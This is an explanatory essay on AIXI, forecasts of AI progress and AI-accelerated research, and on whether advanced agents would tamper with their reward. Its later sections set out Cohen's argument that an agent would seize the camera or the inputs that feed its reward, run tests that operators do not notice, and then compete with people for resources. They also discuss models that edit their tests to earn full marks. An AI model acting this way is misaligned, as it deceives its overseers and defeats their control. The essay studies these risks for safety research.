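*From AGI to ASI* puts AIXI at the top of its scale of intelligence, but bases its account of growth on other evidence, mostly economic trends. Genewein and colleagues start with effective compute, which is available computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. They estimate its yearly growth by multiplying three factors: computing power per dollar grows about 1.5-fold, spending on hardware 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms 3-fold. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10.

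At that rate, effective compute grows ten-billion-fold in ten years. Small disagreements about the factors also compound. Genewein and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows 6-fold a year, which makes the yearly product 22.5. After ten years, the two forecasts differ by a factor of about 3,300.

AIXI's theory does not determine how quickly capability grows with computing power, because that depends on the algorithm. If compute grows tenfold a year, capability grows linearly when each further gain takes ten times as much compute as the last, and exponentially when capability is proportional to compute. AIXItl's time per action doubles with each bit added to the programs it considers, so ten times the computing power lets it consider programs that are 3.3 bits longer. Ten years of tenfold growth would add 33 bits, or about four characters of text, a far smaller gain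 than neural networks have made from better hardware.

Genewein and colleagues describe four pathways from human-level AI to superintelligence, and say all four could operate at once. Companies could keep scaling up computing power, models and data. Researchers could find new kinds of algorithm. Large groups of AI systems could work together and achieve more than any one system could alone. AI systems could also speed up AI research.

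They divide recursive improvement into three kinds, each with a parallel in human history. AI systems can produce better code and designs for their successors, much as evolution changed human genes. They can produce proofs, tools and training data that later systems reuse, much as people pass on their culture. They can also specialise, which frees resources for more specialists.

In the second kind, what a system learns also makes it better at learning. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go, trained a network to predict the moves its search preferred, as MuZero does. The network also guided the search, so each round of training made the next search better. AlphaZero became better at finding good moves to learn from without its designers having to change its architecture. AIXI has no such loop, because it already searches everything.

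The pathways may also run into obstacles. Genewein and colleagues list seven, each with something that might overcome it:

| Possible obstacle | What might overcome it |
|---|---|
| High-quality training data run out | Simulations, and data that AI systems generate themselves |
| Money, chips or energy cannot grow fast enough | Income from AI, and more efficient systems |
| Large neural networks turn out to be insufficient | New methods, perhaps found with AI's help |
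| Research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out | More, and better, artificial researchers |
| Systems trained on human ideas cannot form new concepts | Learning from raw data, or large groups of systems |
| Nobody can test superhuman systems well enough to improve them | AI systems that help to design and run the tests |
| Governments or companies deliberately slow development | Economic and military competition |

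For the fourth obstacle, they cite an estimate that keeping computer chips improving at their historical rate takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, 18 times as many artificial researchers could run at the same cost after little more than a year. But those researchers would still have to wait for experiments, and some experiments, such as making a new chip, cannot go much faster.

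Genewein and colleagues do not know whether each obstacle would delay progress or stop it. With low confidence, they think AI will either level off before human level or pass it fairly smoothly. They also expect progress to be uneven across tasks. The Legg–Hutter score rises smoothly with computing power if the algorithms are ideal, but a real system may be far above human level at one task and below it at another.

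Unevenness can slow growth considerably. Suppose AI makes half of the work in a research project ten times as fast and does not help with the other half. The project then takes 55 per cent of the original time. Making the first half instantaneous would only reduce this to 50 per cent.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

AI companies have begun to publish figures on the last of the four pathways. Activity is the easiest quantity to measure. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of AI agent work for every day of human work by mid-August. The agents' total had been below the human total until June. However, somebody had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of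 what the agents wrote. OpenAI's second report with the same main title, published in November, still describes the agents' performance as uneven.

Output is harder to interpret. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, studied 41 main contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. It asked language models to estimate how long each contribution would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, the estimated total exceeded 24 hours on 8 per cent of contributors' working days, up from 2 per cent a year earlier. Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built differently.

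At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, contributors added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates how this affects research output. If coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, then by a standard economic formula the researcher's total output grows by a factor of the square root of 8, or 2.83. Kwa lowers this to about 2.5, since AI may write longer code for the same purpose, and people may write barely useful programs because doing so is now easy. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the analysis.

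The formula assumes that researchers can partly make up for slow tasks by doing more of the fast ones, unlike in the example of the project with two halves. Kwa defends this assumption by pointing out that the amount of code grew eightfold. If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, even infinitely fast coding would only have doubled it. The defence is weaker if much of the extra code has little use, because that code would then be no evidence that more coding can make up for slower tasks.

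Progress in AI also depends on computing power for experiments, so it speeds up less than the researchers' work does. Kwa discusses a rule of thumb in which the speed-up in progress is the speed-up in researchers' work raised to the power 0.55. If researchers work 2.5 times as fast, progress is then about 1.7 times as fast.

In November 2026, METR published an estimate based on the models' capabilities instead of the amount of code. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI.

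METR's estimate is very uncertain. The acceleration ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4-fold if one includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that the team found most informative. Most of the tasks had clear answers, so the result may not hold for messier work. Tests of AI research itself would be more direct, but METR (2026) noted in July that most of them have either no human results for comparison or only a human score after 8 or 40 hours of work.

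Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Applying the rule of thumb to Kwa's estimate, which started from code, gives a similar result. The agreement is encouraging but may be partly luck, since both figures have wide margins of error and come from different months.

Future progress depends on whether the acceleration causes further acceleration, which a single measurement of the current pace can't show. For example, if progress is now twice as fast as before and stays at that pace, what used to take ten years will take five. If the pace instead doubles again each time the field completes what used to be a year's progress, the first year's worth takes six months, the next takes three, and all ten take just under a year.

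Forecasters are leaning towards the faster scenario. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation would lead to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Lifland and colleagues now expect that in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown, an AI company would choose fully automated researchers over the best human researchers working without AI. They rely partly on METR's finding that no bottleneck or strongly diminishing return is visible yet, which Mowshowitz (2026) also stresses in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. But *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, warns that extreme scenarios may be hard either to detect or to rule out in advance. The absence of a visible bottleneck today is weak evidence that none will appear later.

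An obstacle's effect is hard to predict, as OpenAI's September figures show. In August, the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. In the workloads it analysed, the computing power allocated to models of that class fell by 59 per cent in a week, but researchers moved to other models, which made up for about 85 per cent of the decline. A forecast based only on the restriction would have greatly overestimated the drop in total research.

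### The limit may depend on the route

In all these forecasts, more computing power moves a system towards a fixed endpoint. Wyeth questions whether an agent embedded in the world has a single endpoint, since its environment contains other computers whose power may grow too. He writes that the result of studying such agents by letting computing power increase without limit "may be path dependent", because it might matter how the increase is divided between the agent and its environment.

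A guessing game shows how this could happen. In each round, the agent guesses whether an opponent will show heads or tails, and it earns a reward of 1 if it is correct. The opponent chooses using a pseudorandom generator with a new secret 100-bit key for each game. We assume the agent can do no better than try keys one by one. It can try 2⁴⁰ keys per game this year, and this number doubles every year.

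If the opponent's key stays at 100 bits, the agent can try every key within a game after 60 years. From then on, it can find the key and predict the remaining rounds, so its average reward approaches 1 as its computers get faster. If the opponent also gets better computers and lengthens its key by one bit a year, the agent can never try more than one in 2⁶⁰ of the possible keys, and its average reward stays at about 0.5. In both cases, the agent's computing power grows at the same rate and without limit.

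AIXI would earn close to 1 in any long enough game, whatever the length of the key, because it tries all the keys at once. It is therefore the right endpoint only for the first case. Real systems may often be closer to the second. Genewein and colleagues mention computer security, where cheaper and more capable AI gives both attackers and defenders a reason to use much more of it. A company whose AI improves tenfold will not necessarily win more often if its rivals' AI improves as much.

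### Does a known endpoint help a forecaster?

A defender of AIXI could accept all this and still argue that having an upper bound improves forecasts. Genewein and colleagues expect AIXI's upper bound to become more relevant as AI gets more intelligent.

Knowing the ceiling helps a forecast only if the ceiling is close enough to affect growth during the forecast period. In the logistic example, suppose capability starts at 1 and has a growth rate of 1 per year, but forecasters disagree about whether the ceiling is 1,000 or 1,000,000.

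| Years | Capability if the ceiling is 1,000 | Capability if the ceiling is 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 19.7 | 20.1 |
| 5 | 129 | 148 |
| 10 | 957 | 21,552 |

After three years the two forecasts differ by only 2 per cent, less than any realistic measurement error. Knowing the ceiling would hardly have improved a three-year forecast, though it would have been essential for a ten-year one. AIXI is harder to use as a ceiling because nobody can calculate its score, so a forecaster cannot tell whether AI is in its third year on such a curve or its tenth.

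Genewein and colleagues concede that negative results from theory may be "somewhat vacuous in practice". For example, no superintelligence will play provably perfect chess, but imperfect programs already beat every human. Forecasting what AI will be able to do requires knowing how good a feasible approximation can be. They suspect that for many problems the only way to find out is to build the approximation and run it.

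The ceiling is more useful where progress depends on information rather than computation. Suppose a coin lands heads either 50 or 51 per cent of the time, and an ideal reasoner starts out undecided. It needs about 15,000 tosses, on average, to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right answer. AIXI would need about as many, even if it had already ruled out every other hypothesis. If the coin can be tossed only once a minute, a forecaster can therefore be confident that any future system with only the tosses to go on will need about ten days on average to reach those odds, however intelligent it is.

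## Do today's AI systems behave as AIXI would?

The limit on learning about the coin holds for every system. Most other conclusions about AIXI apply to a real system only if it behaves at least roughly like AIXI. AIXI Labs, a London research non-profit that announced its launch in July 2026, expects some systems to do so. Its core team is Cole Wyeth, Marcus Hutter and Aram Ebtekar.

### The convergence claim

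AIXI Labs believes that reinforcement learning agents approach "some version of AIXI" as they grow more powerful, provided that they are long-horizon and continual. A long-horizon agent works towards results many steps ahead, and a continual agent keeps learning while people use it. The organisation says the claim needs more rigour, and is unsure how the convergence will proceed or how close the agents will come to AIXI.

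It lists four open questions. Two are about real agents: how an agent inside the world should reason about itself as it improves, and how limits on computing power and model size affect the preference for simple hypotheses. The other two are about the ideal: how to rescale the universal prior so that its probabilities sum to one, and whether some limit-computable predictor is better than Solomonoff's. Until researchers answer the last two, "some version of AIXI" does not refer to a single endpoint.

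A commenter on the announcement accepts that researchers can, in theory, define a series of long-horizon agents that approaches something like AIXI, but sees little reason to believe that the systems companies train with popular methods follow such a series. The earlier results on approximations support only the theoretical claim, because they concern programs designed to approach AIXI.

Wyeth's minimum position is weaker than either claim. He provisionally treats AIXI as the simplest model rich enough to contain the problems of aligning a superintelligence, or getting it to do what people want. That could be right even if no real system ever converged on AIXI.

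### A comparison part by part

Companies train large language models in two main stages. The first, pretraining, is the text prediction described earlier. In the second, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as repairing a program, a grader scores the results, and the training method adjusts the network's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. After training, people normally use the model without sending it any scores.

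Wyeth compared this kind of system with AIXI in *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* (March 2026), and warned that his career gives him a reason to judge the theory favorably. The table comes mostly from his account.

| Part | AIXI | Today's language models | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned predictive model | A mixture of all computable environments | A network trained to predict text | Fairly close before reinforcement learning |
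| Explicit planning | Compares every possible future | The network produces actions directly | Weak |
| Reward seen during use | Part of every percept | Used in training, normally absent afterwards | Missing |
| Fixed goal | Total reward, by definition | Whatever tendencies training produced | Disputed |
| Lifelong learning | Updates on every percept | Picks up patterns from its input, but its weights usually stay fixed | Partial |

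Today's AI systems resemble AIXI most closely in how they predict. A pretrained model gives a probability for whatever comes next, as AIXI's mixture does, and researchers can explain only part of how it arrives at that probability. Reinforcement learning turns the probability from a forecast into a rule for acting. For example, after the words "The coin came up", a pretrained model might give "heads" a probability of 0.5. If training then rewards it only for writing "heads", the probability rises towards 1, although the model has learned nothing about coins.

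AIXI's equation assigns a value to every available action, so anyone who could compute the values would see why the agent prefers one action to another. A network trained by reinforcement learning may plan, but it does not list the plans it rejected or their values. Wyeth concedes that AIXI's theory may therefore overestimate how much access developers have to a model's workings. Agents that choose actions differently can still behave alike, since Self-AIXI also does not search and still approaches AIXI's expected reward under certain assumptions.

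Today's models differ most from AIXI in that they receive no reward during use, and Wyeth expects this to change. Companies want models that work on long tasks and keep learning as they go. He thinks developers would probably update such a model many times during a weeks-long task, and might show it the rewards directly in its input. The convergence claim is about agents of that kind, so the lack of reward in today's models does not refute it, but it does make their behaviour only indirect evidence for the claim.

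In a footnote to the AIXI Labs announcement, Wyeth also admits that his earlier view of language models' limitations has "overall not paid rent in correct predictions". He now thinks that superintelligence may arrive quite soon, and has moved towards more direct work on safety. His failed predictions are a reason to be careful about treating a poor match in the table as a limit on what language models can do. They are not evidence against AIXI's theory, since the footnote does not trace them to it.

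### Why an advanced agent might tamper with its reward

If a future system did resemble AIXI, its treatment of reward would matter most. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, point out that AIXI's hypotheses include "I receive reward according to which key is pressed on a certain computer". If its operators do deliver reward this way, the hypothesis is true and will probably come to dominate AIXI's beliefs. AIXI would then take control of the key if it found a way.

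Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, extend the argument to advanced agents in general. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* presents their main thought experiment in plain language. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that accurately measures how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to an agent as its reward. The designers hope the agent will improve the world to raise the number.

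From everything the agent has seen, its reward could be either the number on the box or the number that reaches the camera. The agent can find out which by holding a piece of paper marked "1" in front of the camera. It then receives a reward of 1 whatever the box displays, which rules out the box hypothesis. From then on, the agent has a reason to control what the camera sees rather than to improve the world.

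Suppose the box displays 0.6, the agent gives up 0.1 reward to run the test, and n steps remain afterwards. If the camera hypothesis, which has weight w, is true, the agent can gain an extra 0.4 at every remaining step. The test is therefore worthwhile when 0.4 · w · n is more than 0.1, that is, when w is above 1/(4n).

| Steps left after the test | The test is worthwhile if w is above |
|---|---|
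| 1 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.025 |
| 1,000 | 0.00025 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00000025 |

Here the agent risks only a small, fixed loss, so the test is worthwhile for any positive w if the agent lives long enough. In the earlier example with three environments, a longer life never made the dangerous experiment worthwhile once the danger had a weight of a quarter.

The general argument has six premises, which Cohen defends one at a time in a later essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*:

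1. An advanced agent generates hypotheses about its surroundings at least as well as a person does. Cohen's example is a conversation with a depressed patient. An agent could hardly do better than a human therapist if it were worse at guessing what causes the depression and what might relieve it.
2. The agent understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on them. Cohen has designed a pessimistic agent that breaks this premise.
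3. The agent has no large initial bias against the camera hypothesis. Cohen compares such a bias to dogmatism, which tends to make people less competent in general.
4. A test that separates the hypotheses exists, and it is cheap according to both. Cohen doubts that human operators could foresee and block every cheap test.
5. If nobody can conceive of a theoretical argument that rules out an achievement, an agent with enough different actions available can probably manage it. Here the achievement is taking control of the reward.
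6. An advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one in any contest that it is possible to win, including a contest with people over resources and infrastructure.

Tampering with a camera would lead to catastrophe only through what the agent does next to protect its reward. It can always use more energy to reduce the chance that an asteroid, a cosmic ray or a person will interfere with the camera. It would therefore compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth, and by the last premise it would win.

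### Where the premises could fail

Whether the premise about initial bias holds depends on what the agent has experienced. Cohen accepts that it probably fails for an agent that has only played chess. "The world is a chessboard, and winning brings reward" is much shorter than a description of Earth, a computer that simulates chess and the memory cell that records the result. If the longer hypothesis takes 30 more bits, its weight is about a billionth of the other's. With the figures used in the table, the test would then be worthwhile only if the agent had at least about 270 million steps left.

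An agent that works in the real world already needs a model of Earth, so the camera hypothesis adds little to the description. Cohen expects developers to start many advanced agents from pretrained models of the world. These models are the part of today's systems that most resembles AIXI, and they make this premise more plausible.

The test may be risky for the agent if people are watching. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that operators notice the paper and switch the agent off, which ends all its reward. Over a long life, the test is then worthwhile only if w is above about 1/6, and a still longer life does not lower that threshold. Cohen answers that a sufficiently capable agent would look for a test that nobody notices. The disagreement is then over how good the supervision is, which the theory of AIXI does not quantify.

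Designers can also shorten the horizon. The 2021 paper describes BoMAI, a variant of AIXI that maximises reward only within the current episode. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, and the episode ends when the operator leaves. By the time BoMAI could affect the outside world, it has already received all the reward it is designed to maximise. It explores by letting a human mentor choose its actions for a whole episode, and does so more often when it expects to learn more. Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor and defers to the mentor less and less often. Their safety result needs a further assumption, and the full agent, like AIXI, is impossible to run.

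Researchers also disagree about which part of the reward system an agent would attack. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) considers an agent that replaces the program that calculates its reward with one that always returns the maximum. It compares this to a 1954 experiment in which James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into the pleasure centres of rats' brains. Cohen thinks this danger is illusory for an agent that plans with a model of the world. If designers give the agent a known reward program, its model need not represent that program as something the agent could change. The agent would still have a reason to control the program's inputs, as it does with the camera.

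In his essay, Cohen also estimates how likely the premises are to hold, and he describes his numbers as deliberately optimistic. He allows a 10 per cent chance that at least one premise fails for every dangerously advanced agent built by developers who take no precautions against the danger the argument describes. Adding the chances that laws, governments or caution prevent such agents, he gets at most a 61 per cent chance of survival. These numbers are Cohen's own judgements and do not follow from the 2022 argument.

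### Does reward become the goal?

AIXI maximises reward by definition. The argument about the camera applies to a trained network only if the network also tries to get reward, or something that leads to the same behaviour. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, denies that training generally has this effect. *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* quotes his phrase "reward is not the optimization target".

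In this view, reward strengthens whatever computation came before it. Suppose a warehouse robot gets a reward each time it puts a parcel on the right shelf. Training strengthens the computations that led to the reward, such as those that recognise parcels and find shelves. It can strengthen a motive to seek reward only if the robot was already choosing actions because they would bring reward. Every reward in training also came with a correctly placed parcel, so we can't tell from the robot's scores whether it pursues reward or correct placement. People make a similar comparison with evolution, which selected humans for having descendants but produced many who use contraception.

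Cohen replies by describing tasks in which the agent has to discover what earns reward. For example, an agent might play a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it must use the first few attempts at each game to test ideas about where the points come from, then act on the best one. An agent that succeeds in a wide range of such games must be able to pursue reward deliberately. Cohen expects it to try the same strategy elsewhere and find that it works there too.

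Cohen's opponents answered that humans approach a new game with expectations about what counts as success, and then revise them. Cohen thinks this describes the same strategy, since the reward defines success in these games. He also rejects the argument that humans learn from reward without devoting their lives to dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward. He says humans also have innate drives, such as sexual attraction, so they are not pure reinforcement learners.

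The video games show that a capable agent must be able to work out what earns reward, but not that it ultimately pursues reward. A person might study a game's scoring system because a friend asked them to win. Whether an agent that uses a strategy in games would use it everywhere, as Cohen argues, depends on how training generalises.

Wyeth takes a position between them in *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)* (May 2026). He thinks models probably do rely on context-specific rules of thumb for very short tasks, but that training increasingly favours exploring and planning to maximise reward as tasks become longer and more varied. A network might instead learn some stranger goal that earns just as much reward in training, but Wyeth does not find this very reassuring.

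He describes three ways in which a system trained for reward might stop pursuing it. Developers might stop using rewards to update the system once people are using it. The system might become intelligent enough to reflect on itself and lose interest in reward. Or it might have pursued a substitute all along that went together with reward until some circumstance, such as the year, changed. Wyeth has become less worried about the last two. He argues that a network that performs well across many changes of circumstance has generalised well, so a change of date that broke its goal should also break its abilities.

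But training can correct a lack of ability and still leave the robot with a goal other than reward. If the robot cannot recognise a parcel, it loses reward, and training corrects the fault. Pursuing tidy shelves instead of reward loses it nothing if the two always go together. More training of the same kind cannot then distinguish the two goals, just as more of the same data cannot distinguish two hypotheses that both predict it. The network's initial conditions therefore influence which goal it acquires, and AIXI's definition does not specify those conditions.

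### Goals that an agent has to learn

A commenter on Wyeth's March post raises a related objection, that AIXI's theory assumes somebody has already given the agent its goal. Designers of real systems often cannot write a formula for a helpful answer or a well-run company, so they have to train a second network to estimate how good an outcome is. The system's goal is then an estimate, which can be wrong and can change with further training.

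Strong planning makes such errors more harmful. Suppose an agent estimates the value of 1,000 plans, each really worth 0.5, and gets every estimate right except one, which it puts at 1. If it compares all the plans, it will choose the overvalued one every time, whereas if it picked at random it would choose that plan once in a thousand times on average.

Wyeth answers that AIXI also has to learn what produces its rewards, because that mechanism is part of its environment. If AIXI gave too much initial weight to a mistaken hypothesis, it could believe in a bizarre source of reward and avoid the actions that would correct this belief. Its behavior might then look much like that of a network that had learned the wrong goal.

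The resemblance between AIXI and a network is useful but incomplete. When AIXI receives evidence against its hypothesis, it changes its plans and continues to maximise reward. A network whose goal is tidy shelves might learn exactly how its reward works and still carry on tidying, because it may have no mistaken belief for the new information to correct.

### Reward as a message

The commenter who separated theory from practice thinks AIXI solves a different problem from the one developers face. AIXI only has to maximise reward, whereas developers use reward to tell a system what they want and have little use for a learner that ignores it. The commenter finds the result about the camera unsurprising, because it concerns learners for which reward never had to convey what anyone wanted.

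The commenter thinks that current training methods remain in use partly because they keep the reward informative. Reinforcement learning proceeds in episodes that end when someone or something can judge the result, and developers keep the source of the reward fairly secure. Pretraining on human text may also make it easier to predict how a model will extend what it has learned. Developers might lengthen the episodes, but they would need a way to keep the reward informative.

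The commenter considers an assistance game a better model. In this game, a machine tries to help a person without knowing exactly what the person wants, and the machine treats rewards and instructions as evidence about the person's wishes. People know that everything they observe reaches them through their eyes and ears, yet they still learn what others want, and a machine that models its own camera might do the same.

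In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains why designers cannot simply type "make the world better" into a reinforcement learner. Nobody has a clear method for turning that sentence, together with the agent's actions and observations, into a program that chooses the intended actions. Language models have since weakened this point, because they routinely act on written instructions. It is less clear whether they would keep following the intended meaning if they searched much harder for ways to score well.

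Wyeth doubts that assistance games avoid the difficulty. The designers must specify whom the machine should help, and defining that person as "whoever controls this terminal" would give the machine a reason to seize the terminal. They must also specify how a person's behaviour reveals their wishes, even though people make many kinds of mistakes. He knows of no way to build superintelligence without reinforcement learning on long and varied tasks.

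Some proposals would bring systems closer to AIXI's problem. *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* discusses one in which a network would calculate rewards from a user's goal and measurements of the world. If the user wanted to get fitter, the reward might depend on heart rate, hours of sleep and number of steps. An agent that learned from such rewards for months would receive rewards during use and keep learning, the two respects in which today's models fall furthest short of the convergence claim. It would also have an incentive to tamper with the pedometer, because a false step count could increase its reward.

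Estimates of the risk of catastrophic misalignment vary with the kind of training. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* cites three that its author gave in early 2024: 5 to 10 per cent from scaling up pretrained models alone, 10 to 15 per cent from reinforcement learning that accidentally selects a misaligned character, and 20 to 25 per cent from large amounts of reinforcement learning on long tasks that affect the world. The last kind of training is the closest to AIXI's problem. How widely it is used will depend on companies' choices as well as on the theory of learning.

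### Telling the pursuit of reward from a rewarded habit

AI systems have often earned high scores in ways their designers did not intend. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter cite a long list of cases compiled by the researcher Victoria Krakovna, but note that a reader could blame each one on a carelessly chosen objective. The cases are also weak evidence of convergence on AIXI, because a system can exploit a faulty score without having high scores as its goal.

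A programming model might learn in training to edit the tests that check its work, because this earns full marks. If it edits the tests again in a new task, it may be pursuing reward or repeating a habit that training rewarded. An experimenter can distinguish between these explanations by changing what earns reward, letting the model find out, and watching what it does.

| What the model learns about the grader | Habit of editing tests | Tries to repair the program | Pursues reward |
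|---|---|---|---|
| Edited tests earn full marks | Edits the tests | Repairs the program | Edits the tests |
| The grader uses its own copy of the tests | Edits the tests | Repairs the program | Repairs the program |
| The grader ignores the program and rewards the word "blue" | Edits the tests | Repairs the program | Writes "blue" |

If a model cheats at a high rate in the first situation, it is not reliably trying to repair the program, but it could be cheating out of habit or in pursuit of reward. The second situation distinguishes habit from reward-seeking, but there a reward-seeker behaves the same as an honest programmer. All three kinds of model behave differently only in the third situation, which, like the paper in front of the camera, separates the reward from everything that used to accompany it.

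Even if a language model wrote "blue", that would not show that it was pursuing reward. It has been trained to follow instructions, so it may treat a description of the grader as a request. To test this, the experimenter would need to have the user also say that they want a working program and do not care about the score. If the model still wrote "blue", and did the same with many other arbitrary rewards, pursuit of reward would be the simplest explanation. If it repaired the program, it might care about the user's wishes, or it might expect that obeying them would earn more reward in the long run.

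An experiment on a model that has finished training also leaves out continual learning. AIXI Labs plans to test hypotheses from its theory on agents built from language models. It does not intend to recommend training that would make these agents more like AIXI, and says it would rather advise against it.

### What could carry over to an imperfect match

Wyeth accepts that claims about AIXI will hold for real systems only in the limit, if at all. He therefore looks for claims that are robust to constant factors, meaning they stay true when some quantity in the real system is ten or a thousand times larger or smaller than in the ideal one.

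In the camera test, suppose AIXI gives the camera hypothesis a weight of 0.01, and a real agent that also maximises the reward it sees gives it 0.00001, a thousandth as much. With a million steps left, the test is worthwhile for any weight above 0.00000025, so both agents run it. With a thousand steps left, the threshold is 0.00025, so only AIXI does. A reward-maximising agent will therefore still run a test that sacrifices little reward when its weight is a thousand times smaller than AIXI's, provided it looks far enough ahead.

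When the test is risky, knowing what AIXI would do is a poor guide to an agent that only resembles it. With a 10 per cent chance of shutdown, an agent had to give the camera hypothesis a weight of about 1/6 or more to run the test, however long it had left. An agent that gives the hypothesis a weight of 0.25 therefore runs the test, and one that gives it 0.125 does not.

Wyeth thinks constant factors would probably be enough to ruin an attempt to give a system exactly the right values. In the example with 1,000 plans, one wrong estimate decided what the agent did. He is more hopeful about a system that avoids doing much damage while it repeatedly asks people what they want, so that it can get closer to the right goal over time.

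The guarantee about BoMAI's requests for help is robust in this way. BoMAI has some probability of asking for help in each episode, and the expected sum of the squares of these probabilities is finite. This holds for any positive weight that BoMAI initially gives to the true hypotheses about the world and its mentor, so an error in the weight changes the limit on the sum but doesn't remove it. The limit may still be very large. If the combined weight of the true hypotheses is 2⁻³⁰ instead of 1/2, the proof allows a sum about 500 million times as high, and BoMAI might ask for help in every episode for longer than a mentor's lifetime.
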